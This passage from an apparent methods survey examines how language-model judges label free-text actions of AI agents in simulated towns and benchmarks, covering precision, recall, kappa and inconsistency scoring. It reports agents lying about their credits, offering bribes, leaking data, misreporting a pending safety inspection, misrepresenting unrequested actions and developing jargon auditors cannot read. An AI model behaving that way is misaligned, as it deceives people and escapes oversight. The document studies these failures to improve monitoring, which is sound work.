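For acts that have their own tool, the judge's flags are a poor substitute for the log. The judge produced 414 flags in Grok's world, where the software recorded 183 crimes, and 23 in GPT-5-mini's, where it recorded two. One reason is that the judge also flagged failed attempts and mentions of a crime, so an agent that stole credits and then noted the theft in its memory would be flagged twice. The researchers ignored the judge's flags for these acts and kept only those for deception.

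They then checked each deception flag against the software's records. If an agent had said it was short of credits, they looked up its balance in the ledger. They checked claims about votes or proposals against the voting records, and claims about what somebody had done against the log of actions.

| World | Raw flags | Verified | Declared experiments | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
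| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The judge's precision depends on how unverifiable flags are counted. In the mixed world, 12 of 28 flags were confirmed as lies, a precision of 43%. Excluding the nine unverifiable flags raises it to 12 of 19, or 63%. If all nine were lies, it would be 21 of 28, or 75%. A study that reports only one of these figures should at least explain which it chose.

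The upper end may be closer to the truth than it looks. The researchers' example of an unverifiable claim is an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. But they also note that no tool can alter the ledger, so the boast was false if the agent meant it literally. It seems odd to call such a claim unverifiable just because it left no trace.

A verified flag also doesn't prove a lie, because the ledger can show that a statement was false but not that the speaker knew it. In one verified case, an agent called Genome announced "1 CC sent" (one ComputeCredit) two seconds after the transfer had failed for lack of funds. Genome may have lied, or the model may have overlooked the error message. The case for deception is much stronger with Mira, an agent in Grok's world that told others it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15. Mira repeated the plea over time, so an outdated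 balance in the prompt can't explain it.

Researchers can use the ledger to check whether a message is true, but not whether the agent intended to deceive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used private notes to judge intent, though such notes don't establish whether a message is true. Agents in Emergence World keep diaries, so a researcher could check both the truth of a message and the intent behind it.

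### True accusations marked as lies

Many of the 14 false flags were on accurate reports of crimes. In Gemini's world, one agent filed a complaint that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. Both acts are in the log, but the judge marked the complaint as fabricated.

The judge probably made this mistake because it could not look anything up. It saw actions in batches of 50, with the details of each cut off after 300 characters. If the theft happened a few hours earlier, it was in a different batch. The judge's instructions were to look for "deliberate false claims about world state", but they did not include the world state. The judge could only go by how a message sounded, and a furious accusation sounds much like a smear.

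Worlds with more crime give the judge more chances to make this kind of error, because they have more victims whose true reports it can mistake for deception. Claude's world had no crimes to report, which may be part of why it had no false flags. Raw counts would therefore tend to exaggerate lying in the most violent worlds and penalise the agents who report the violence.

The remaining false flags include offers to buy votes. In all four flags on Claude's agents in the mixed world, the agent openly offered credits for a vote, which is questionable but not a lie. If the aim had been to find any misconduct in speech, these four would count as correct, and precision in the mixed world would rise from 12 of 19 checkable flags to 16 of 19, or 84%.

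### No crimes and the most lies

Claude's world had 18 verified lies, compared with 12 in the mixed world, five in Gemini's and four in Grok's. In all 18, an agent pretended to be poor. It would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Each agent's prompt lists the other residents and roughly how wealthy they are, so some of those neighbours might have been able to tell that the claim was false.

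The other 11 flags in Claude's world came from two experiments that the agents had announced as such. Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or billboard to measure how the population reacted. The town had passed an early rule that public research claims must be testable, and several role descriptions included instructions for agents to run experiments on each other. Akkil and colleagues exclude these flags from their count of 18 and acknowledge that this is a matter of definition. Keeping them separate seems right, since a reader who thinks an experiment can still deceive people can add them back and get 29.

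A safety test based on the tools alone would have given Claude's world a perfect score. This is a good reason to measure speech separately, but much weaker evidence that Claude lies more than the other models.

The judge flags each message separately, so an agent that sends the same sob story to five neighbours gets five flags. The researchers estimate that Claude's 29 flags represent about six episodes, including the experiments, and one or two agents could have been behind all of them.

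Adjusting for time almost eliminates the difference between the 18 verified lies in Claude's world and the four in Grok's. Claude's ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so their world had 0.12 verified lies per agent-day. Grok's had four in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10. The rate in Gemini's world was much lower, at 0.03, and would still be well below Claude's if all eight of Gemini's unverifiable flags were lies. If the mixed world's unverifiable flags were also counted as lies, it would have 21, more than Claude's 18.

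In the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues attribute 10 of the 12 verified lies to Gemini's agents and none to Claude's. (They also attribute three to Grok's agents, which makes 13, so one of these figures must be wrong.) They conclude that lying depends on the model in the same way as crime does. But Claude's agents lied more than Gemini's in the single-model worlds, so the runs don't show which model is more prone to lying, if either is. At the Claude world's rate, two Claude agents would be expected to tell three or four lies over 15 days. Seeing none is not surprising when lies come in a handful of episodes.

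The paper pays too little attention to timing. The judge flagged nothing in Claude's world before April 7, the tenth day of a run that began on March 29, so a one-week test would have found no crimes or lies. Akkil and colleagues' claim that the first week already shows where a world is heading may be true of crime and survival, but it was false for deception in this world.

### Offers that came to nothing

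The researchers also checked for bought votes, bribes and misinformation. Agents in Grok's world made about 25 offers to buy a vote and five to pay for harm to a third agent. Across all the worlds, only two vote deals passed the check. One was a swap of votes in Grok's world with no money involved. The other was in the mixed world, where the recipient returned the credits and said its vote was not for sale. No bribe succeeded, because the money never arrived, the agent did not do what it was paid for, or it gave the money back.

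Thirty offers of bribes in four days is a notable result even if the bribes failed, because a failed bribe is still an attempted bribe. Akkil and colleagues treat the failures as further evidence that actions that sound like violations often aren't, but that doesn't follow.

Three cases of misinformation remained after the check. In one, an agent claimed that a proposal had passed, although the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier and the agent had taken part in the vote. In another, an agent filed a complaint denying thefts that are recorded in the log.

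The third case is more doubtful. An agent in the mixed world referred to a resident called Lux v1.07, who never existed. But the survivors had submitted a proposal to create Lux, and the language model running the town hall had marked it as implemented. Two of the survivors published a welcome letter. Depending on when the agent made its claim, it may have been relying on the official record, in which case the mistake was the town hall model's.

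### One run per world and one judge

The published figures come from one run per world, which the researchers chose as representative. They ran each configuration several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent while the numbers varied, but they don't say by how much. The variation probably doesn't matter when comparing Claude's zero crimes with Gemini's hundreds, but it matters a great deal when comparing 18 lies with 12. Publishing the totals from every run would easily show how large it was. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the company Pathway, told Live Science that the danger with such tests is overinterpreting single runs. Akkil and colleagues agree, and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

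The researchers also used cheaper versions of the models, because 15 days of continuous activity is expensive. They describe the models as matched by cost, but the match is loose. Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, while "mini" and "Flash" are names for small, fast models, and the Grok version does not reason before it answers. These differences may explain some of the contrast between Claude's orderly town and Grok's short-lived one.

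The largest gap in the deception audit is that it didn't measure recall for lies. The researchers checked that the judge had flagged every punch, theft and arson, which can be identified by tool name. For lies, they checked only the messages the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed. The judge flagged 81 of 70,489 actions. If one in a thousand of the others were a lie, it would have missed about 70, and with 39 verified cases its recall would be 36%.

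The judge also left more actions unjudged in some worlds than in others. When judging a batch of 50 actions failed for technical reasons, the software recorded all of them as harmless. This happened four times each in Claude's and Grok's worlds and once in Gemini's. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the agents in Gemini's world, so its ratings of them may have been more lenient or influenced by their familiar style. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias but did not measure it. It would affect the comparison in which Claude looks worst. A second judge from another company would be an easy way to check for it.

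### The follow-up with newer models

Emergence AI released a second round of the experiment in September 2026. It lasted 16 days and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the researchers staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false information from each other without checking it, and voted to "kill" another agent. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that Grok's world again died out on the fourth day, so the first extinction seems less likely to have been an accident of one run.

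In the new round, the agents also developed their own jargon, which made their speech harder to audit. Within days, the researchers could no longer understand many of the messages. The share they couldn't understand reached nearly 55% in Gemini's world, 50% in GPT's and over 40% in Claude's, but mostly stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. The researchers did decode some phrases, such as "clean null", which appeared 863 times in GPT's world. It came to mean a confirmed absence of any signal, which agents then used as proof. Nobody can check such a claim against a ledger until they know what it means.

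## Judging the content of actions with language models

In Emergence World, no tool recorded lies, so researchers had to search the log for them after the run. Two older benchmarks avoided this problem because the harmful acts in their games were labeled before any agent played.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s, whose code determines in advance everything that can happen. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. They marked every line where something morally relevant happens and recorded whether it is good or bad, whom it affects, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the bad things it does to others.

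The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, uses choose-your-own-adventure stories in which the agent picks from a menu. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, a given choice always leads to the same next scene, and each scene has fixed labels. For a label Y, a scene s and an action a, the distribution

P(Y | s, a)

therefore puts all its probability on one value. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the labels cover thirteen ethical violations, four kinds of power-seeking, and disutility. Researchers still use them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they provide the count of violations in a test of whether small models can restrain a stronger agent by scoring each listed choice.

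Labels written in advance also involve moral judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an act if any of several ethical traditions would consider it relevant, a standard others might find too broad. But they made each judgement only once, and every agent that performs the act gets the same label.

Nobody can label Ruth's free-text sentence before the model writes it. A label added afterwards depends on who reads the sentence and what else they know, so P(Y | s, a) may be spread over several values.

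### From a sentence to a label

Labelling a free-text log takes six steps:

1. Choose the unit that gets a label, such as a sentence, an action or a whole episode.
2. Write definitions of the labels, including what to do with attempts and unclear cases.
3. Supply context, such as earlier messages, the rules of the town and the grounded variables.
4. Collect labels, preferably from several judges.
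5. Have people label some of the same units without seeing the judges' answers, and compare.
6. Report how often judges and people disagreed, and on what.

The first and third steps can change the result as much as the choice of judge can. Suppose Ruth's model writes on Thursday, "While the baker is in the cellar, Ruth takes 28 coins from the till and notes the amount in his account book."

| What the judge reads | A reasonable label |
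|---|---|
| Only the words "Ruth takes 28 coins from the till" | Theft |
| The whole action, including the note in the book | Unclear, perhaps a loan without permission |
| The action and a message from Tuesday in which the baker tells Ruth to take her wages from the till | No harm |
| All of this and a ledger showing that he paid her wages on Wednesday | Theft |
| The whole week, including Saturday, when Ruth tears the page out of the book | Theft and concealment |

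The label changes four times, although Ruth's sentence stays the same. A report of 50 thefts in the town is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the information the judge was given. A lack of context probably caused many of the false flags in Emergence World.

A judge that reads one action at a time may miss a misleading one, as an example in Jia, Tong and colleagues' *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) shows. An agent that handles building permits through tool calls first looks up the records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. Its second call writes a summary stating that the check found no blocking discrepancy, and its third closes the permit. The software recorded a forbidden tool call at the third step. The second call looks like routine paperwork to a judge that hasn't also read the result of the first.

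Judging whole episodes is harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human annotators on 200 cases of coding agents at work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read files it should not have. They did worse at judging whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

Labelling a whole episode also requires a rule for combining judgements of its parts. The audits in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) score each conversation from 1 to 10 on its worst behaviour. This is sensible for short conversations of similar length, but in a simulated town it would penalise agents that survive longer, since they have more chances to do something bad.

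### Attempts, thoughts and deeds

In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed a judge to decide whether an agent's tool calls were safe. They define an action as unsafe if it triggers a harmful outcome in the given situation, and still count it as unsafe if the simulator blocks it. Their example is a command to delete everything on a computer, which the simulated system might refuse for lack of permission.

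If Ruth tries to rob an empty till, the definition by Zhou and colleagues counts the action in full. Jiminy Cricket would give it half the score of a successful theft, and Emergence World's crime count would leave it out. The first definition is the best of the three for studying the model that plays Ruth, because whether the model misbehaved doesn't depend on the adjudicator's ruling.

Their judge, GPT-4o, received this definition and a description of the scenario's potential risks, and had to give a reason for each label. It reached 95% accuracy against the majority vote of three people, higher than a combined vote of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. Zhou and colleagues credit both the definition and the risk descriptions, but they did not test the definition alone, so the descriptions may be mostly responsible for the result. Nobody could write such descriptions for Ruth's town, because its designer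 doesn't know in advance what the agents will do.

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each action several labels. The researchers took 157 recorded episodes of agents using tools, cut each one off at a point where the next step could do harm, and varied the details to produce 1,249 items. In one variation, the computer that a user wants to shut down at midnight runs an intensive-care monitor instead of video software. Each of 20 models then wrote the agent's next thought and next action, which could be a tool call, a command or a message, but no simulated world responded to the action.

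Three judges voted on three separate questions:

- How clearly does the thought recognise the risk? The levels run from D0, where the model treats the request as routine, to D3, where it spells out a future consequence.
- What kind of action is it? The six options are carrying out the request, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, gathering information, proposing an alternative and refusing.
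- Is the action safe? For this question only, the judges also received a description of the risk.

Shang and colleagues also distinguish requests that have a safe path, meaning at least one action would both fulfil the request and avoid the risk, from requests that have none.

| Models | Unsafe actions with a safe path | Unsafe actions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
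| Other open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models were less safe when no safe path existed. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a model that carries out every request is bound to act unsafely in these cases. The figures for frontier models are still worrying, because these models could have refused or suggested something else. They did propose alternatives in 26.7 to 31.0% of cases without a safe path, and they rarely refused when one existed. A simple safe/unsafe label would not distinguish this behaviour from that of a model that refuses everything.

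The separate labels also show that models that recognised a risk generally acted more safely, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely in about half of the cases where it had spelled out the consequences. Of 86 cases where a model had originally acted safely, 45 became unsafe when a safeguard was removed so that nobody could review the action before it took effect.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *The Shadow Self* between considering a risky act and doing it. They placed 21 agents in invented workplaces, gave them harmless instructions and a set of tools, and put them under some pressure. The agents could call up to ten tools before writing a final message. GPT-4o read each run, including the agent's reasoning, and looked for the specific risky act that the scenario was designed to invite.

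On average, agents considered a risky act in 24.8% of runs and committed it in 20.9%, or about 84% of the runs where they considered it. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate of risky acts, 10.7%, although it considered them relatively often. Across all agents, the most common risk type was disclosing sensitive data, which they considered in 53.6% of runs and did in 41.5%. They considered blackmail in only 0.3% of runs and committed it in 0.3%.

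This measure depends on what an agent writes down. If Ruth's model produces no reasoning, a judge can't know whether she thought about the till before she went looking for extra work. Even an agent that writes out its reasoning may leave out some of what it considered. The difference between the two rates is therefore best treated as a minimum for how often agents hold back.

Chen, Su and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 recognises risky acts better than it avoids them. It judged the act ethical in only 3.25% of cases but committed such an act in 20% of runs. Zhou and colleagues observed that models acting as judges can recognise dangers they overlook as agents. These findings are a good argument for using language models as judges, even when the judge is no more capable than the agents.

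### Rare harms and false flags

Suppose a log contains 10,000 free-text actions, of which 1% are harmful. A judge flags 90% of the harmful actions (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 actions the judge flags are harmful, a precision of about 15%. The judge rarely misjudges an action, but there are 99 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones, so even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

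The same judge would have much higher precision on a benchmark with many harmful actions. If 20% of the actions were harmful, about the share of risky runs in *The Shadow Self*, it would produce 1,800 true flags and 400 false ones, a precision of 82%. Precision measured on such a benchmark therefore shouldn't be applied to a town where harmful actions are rare.

False alarms also hide differences between models. If a second model behaved twice as badly, with 200 harmful actions in 10,000, the judge would produce 670 flags instead of 585. A reader who compared only the flags would think the second model was 15% worse. In principle, a researcher can correct for this:

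share of harmful actions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first model, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result greatly. If the researcher wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 4%, they would estimate from the same flags that 2.2% of actions were harmful, more than double the true figure.

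A better remedy is to check the flags, as the researchers did with the ledger in Emergence World. Reading 585 flagged actions is feasible. A second judge with the same error rates would reduce the flags to about 106, 81 of them correct, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Two language models given the same misleading excerpt may well make the same mistake.

High accuracy is easy to achieve when harm is rare. The judge in the example is right about 95% of the actions, and a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

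κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The judge in the example has a κ of only 0.25, and the program that never flags anything has a κ of 0.

The same calculation casts doubt on the 95% accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' judge. They report a κ of 0.512 between the judge and people, and 0.625 between two people. If the accuracy and κ come from the same sample, roughly 95% of the actions in it must have had the same label, and a judge that always gave that label would have been about as accurate.

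A filter can also fail by flagging almost nothing. Chen, Su and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 400 runs by GPT-4.1, 80 of which GPT-4o had labelled as risky. Llama Guard flagged six runs, only one of them among the 80, for a recall of about 1%. It may have missed so many because a leak of patient records can consist entirely of polite office language.

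### How far judges agree with people

Several other studies from 2026 checked their judges' ratings against human judgments. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) had GPT-4o score how much agents rationalise unsafe choices. *Chain of Risk* (2026) rated the safety of models' reasoning and answers, and *SecRespond* (2026) graded agents that respond to a computer break-in.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement between judge and people |
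|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Safety of 84 actions | 78.6% |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | Whether the agent took the risky action, in 60 runs | 95% |
| *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* | Rationalisation in 300 pieces of reasoning | 92.3% (weighted κ 0.817) |
| *Chain of Risk* | Severity from 1 to 5, in 80 samples | 84.7% for reasoning, 86.7% for answers |
| *SecRespond* | 60 checkpoints, with 10 runs each | Weighted κ 0.94 |

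The figures in the table can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks and samples differ. Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases on which their judges were split, which lowers their figure. The people in their study agreed with each other only 88.9% of the time on safety, so no judge could have matched all of them. *SecRespond* has the closest agreement, probably because its checkpoints concern technical work with fairly clear answers, but it relied on a single expert. The lower figures are probably more realistic for social conduct like Ruth's.

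In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), six models judged about 350 safety prompts in six languages and were less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. A judge that can identify a punch may therefore be much worse at identifying manipulation.

Disagreement between judges can indicate which labels people should check. When all five judges in Shang and colleagues' validation agreed on an action's safety, they matched the human label 97.4% of the time. A researcher with limited time could therefore check a few unanimous labels and spend the rest of that time on the split ones. However, disagreement was not a useful guide for the adjudicators in Epstein's experiment.

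Running the same judge twice is a weak check on whether its verdicts are correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may also be wrong in places, but the judge's consistency doesn't show which is right.

Recent studies have found little evidence that judges favour their own model family. When Shang and colleagues replaced each judge that shared a developer with the model under test, the share of actions labelled safe changed by at most 2 points. *SecRespond* also found no noticeable favouritism, and its judges differed mainly in strictness. Strictness affects counts of harms more than it affects model rankings, so counts from two judges shouldn't be compared directly.

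Other biases concern the form of a log. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist or wrong details in a call. It tests for these biases by damaging a good run in a known way, so the right answer is certain.

The same method could measure recall in Ruth's town. In the example above, the judge missed 10 harmful actions among the 9,415 it did not flag. A random sample of 500 unflagged actions would contain about 0.5 harmful ones on average, far too few to estimate recall. It would be easier to insert 100 invented frauds into a copy of the log and count how many the judge flags. This would probably overestimate recall, because invented frauds are likely to be more obvious than those an agent tries to hide.

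### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates both scenario creation and judging. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether a model will disable monitoring in a hospital. An auditor model invents the details and plays the user. It also acts as the adjudicator by making up the results of the target model's tool calls. The target responds with messages and tool calls, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation.

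Two features of the judge are useful for labelling logs. It has to quote the relevant passages before it writes a summary, which substantially reduced invented details. The rubric also includes "distractor" dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", because earlier judges sometimes ignored the rubric's instructions and labelled a transcript as misaligned when something else in it stood out. Anthropic reports that the extra dimensions sometimes improved the scores for broad categories, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

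Petri's scores are hard to interpret as rates. A deception score of 0.1, for example, doesn't mean that a model deceives people 10% of the time, because each score averages over many instructions, most of which don't try to provoke the behaviour in question. Adding more instructions that try to provoke it would raise the score. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set from 111 to 181 instructions and used three judges per transcript, calls the absolute values largely arbitrary. Comparing two models on the same instructions is more meaningful.

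The new version also made the scenarios more realistic, partly by making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Several target models then took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. Without a separate label for noticing, like the one in AURA-Eval, such a model could look better behaved than it is.

The auditor also affects the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives, so a study based on Petri should publish the auditor's instructions as well as the judge's. Petri has been independent of Anthropic since May 2026, when a nonprofit took over its development (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

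### What a rubric misses

A judge given definitions of theft, fraud and violence may miss harms that fall outside them. If the older tenants in Ruth's town refuse to speak to newcomers until the newcomers hand over part of their wages, the judge may flag nothing, because nobody steals, lies or threatens anyone. The judge in *The Shadow Self* had an even narrower task, checking for one act per scenario, and could have missed a worse one.

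A catch-all category like Petri's "misaligned behavior" helps, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as misaligned. Alternatively, a researcher can start without categories, read a sample of the log, describe what happens in ordinary words, and group similar descriptions. The researcher then turns the groups into definitions for a judge to apply to the whole log. Shang and colleagues derived their six kinds of action in much the same way, from recurring patterns in what models wrote.

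Reading transcripts can also show how separate labels are related. Petri gave Grok 4 a high score for deceiving users, but the transcripts showed a more specific pattern, in which the model did something nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. Chen, Su and colleagues read 20 runs that ended in a risky act and found that in 16 of them, the agent had recognised the competing values but put efficiency or convenience first. Samples this small can suggest an explanation but can't show how common it is.

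Anthropic researchers read Petri's transcripts to generate hypotheses about whistleblowing. They identified four factors that might lead a model to report its organisation, then varied each one in new runs. The new runs were important because a pattern found in one log may be a coincidence, which the same log can't rule out. The researchers found that models sometimes tried to report explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. A rubric that counted reports of wrongdoing would have included these, and a reader might have taken the total as a sign of strong ethics.

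Reading a random sample of actions is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a new kind of harm occurs once in 1,000 actions, someone who reads 100 random actions has about a 10% chance of seeing it and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Clustering can reduce the reading. Software represents the meaning of each action as a list of numbers and groups actions with similar numbers, so a person can read a few from each group instead of the whole log.

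Clustering can also miss harmful actions. Ruth's lie about her sick mother would probably be grouped with a true statement by a tenant whose mother is ill, because the two sentences are almost identical. A harmful act that occurs only once may not form a group. It would make sense to start by reading the actions that fit no group, and to cluster actions together with their outcomes and the relevant ledger entries. Jargon like that in the second round of Emergence World is also hard to judge this way, because a cluster can show how often a phrase appears but not what the agents mean by it.

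## Measuring how much free-text decisions vary

A free-text action depends partly on chance, so a single run can't show whether it is typical of the model. If Ruth lies to the baker once, her model might produce that lie in 2% of runs or in 98%. Researchers therefore repeat the same situation many times and measure how much the actions differ.

When agents choose from a menu, researchers can measure variation by counting how often the choices differ between runs. Suppose that in 20 runs, an agent asks for a loan 12 times, works a shift 6 times and takes money from the till twice. The 20 runs make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and the choices differ in 108 of them, or 57%. Jensen and colleagues, whose nuclear benchmark uses menus, asked eight models each question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and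 a non-nuclear one in others.

Counting identical answers doesn't show how much free-text decisions vary, because almost no two paragraphs are identical, even when they describe the same decision. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made what they believe was the first attempt to measure this variation in a wargame. Their models wrote recommendations in free text, but no adjudicator acted on them.

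### From word vectors to an inconsistency score

Their measure uses BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed to evaluate machine translation and similar tasks. Older metrics mostly count shared words, and rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore compares meanings in four steps:

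1. An embedding model turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The word "fire" therefore gets a different vector in "open fire" than in "camp fire".
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every token in one text with every token in the other. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Each token keeps only its highest similarity, which matches it with its closest counterpart in the other text.
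4. The program averages these similarities.

For a text x with k tokens and a text y with l tokens, and with all vectors scaled to length 1, the formulas are:

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here, recall (R) and precision (P) measure overlap between two texts and are unrelated to flags. Since F usually falls in a narrow range, the program rescales it to B = (F − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. B is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

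The inconsistency score of n answers is the average of 1 − B over all pairs:

I = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ [1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

To interpret the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then alter its answers in controlled ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging clauses or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more to indicate at least some difference in meaning.

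### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

The scenario adapts the US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. Chinese militia boats are harassing American warships near Taiwan and have fired on a helicopter bringing security personnel to a damaged destroyer. The model writes one paragraph of advice to the US president.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ran each model through 20 simulations of 20 answers each, at the default temperature of 1. All five models' answers varied far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences would explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least.

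The researchers then tested two continuations of the crisis. In both, an American destroyer fires on the militia and causes many casualties. China calls for calm in the "status quo" version and moves to control the sea and airspace around Taiwan in the "revisionist" version. The answers varied less in both versions than in the opening scene, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. For three of the five models, they varied least in the revisionist version, even though that crisis was more dangerous.

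A further experiment compared the effects of random sampling and changes to the prompt. According to the paper's abstract, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most of the models. The detailed results support a weaker claim. At a temperature of 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, the OpenAI models' responses varied across 20 equivalent prompts about as much as they did with sampling at a temperature of 0.2, or less for GPT-4. They varied much more at the default temperature.

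Larger changes to the prompt made the answers vary more. A second set of 20 prompts combined five crises, two roles for the model and two choices of which country to advise. Answers to these varied about as much as they did at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, or 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that all 20 prompts call for the same decision, but good advice for Greece in a dispute with Turkey may well be bad advice for Turkey. The result for simple rewording is more useful because it means that two officers who ask the same question in different words may get different advice, even from a model set to be as predictable as possible.

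These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 on tasks that mostly involve tool calls. Even the newest models often succeeded in one run and failed in the next, although the temperature was set to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Some models were also much more sensitive to rewording than others. Language can also affect decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, where models choose from a menu, some chose a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese.

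*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found much more consistency in free text when it compared models' comments from two runs. Mistral scored 0.88 and the other models scored 0.96 or 0.97. But these are retrieval scores, which measure how well a comment from one run can be used to find its counterparts in the other. A comment that praises a tariff might easily retrieve one that condemns it, because both are about the tariff.

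### Similar words, different orders

The inconsistency score has a similar problem. Shrivastava and colleagues publish examples of answers with their scores, four of which appear below.

| Score | Model | How the two recommendations compare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same: express regret, propose talks and keep forces in place |
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both contact China to calm the situation, and one also asks for a ceasefire |
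| 0.53 | GPT-4o mini | One proposes talks on maritime safety, while the other orders live-fire exercises close to the adversary |
| 0.73 | GPT-4 | Both turn to the United Nations and strengthen defences. One withdraws the destroyer, while the other buys automated defence systems and permits flares and sound cannons |

The pair that scored 0.73 is as inconsistent as the average pair in the most varied set of answers. Its two answers have real differences, but both try to avoid a fight. The pair that scored 0.53 differs more in the way that matters most for safety, despite its lower score. Its prompts came from the set with different crises and roles, so the difference may be justified. The nearly identical pair from Claude reaches the threshold for a difference in meaning.

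A score can also be too low when two answers share most of their words but mean different things. "Order the destroyer to open fire if the boats approach" and "Order the destroyer not to open fire if the boats approach" differ by one word. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger". That would be an inconsistency of 0.15, below the average for rearranged sentences. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several studies in which scores from similar metrics barely changed when a sentence was negated. Shrivastava and colleagues used a newer embedding model, trained to recognise contradictions, which may do better, although one "not" among 100 words still has little weight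 in an average.

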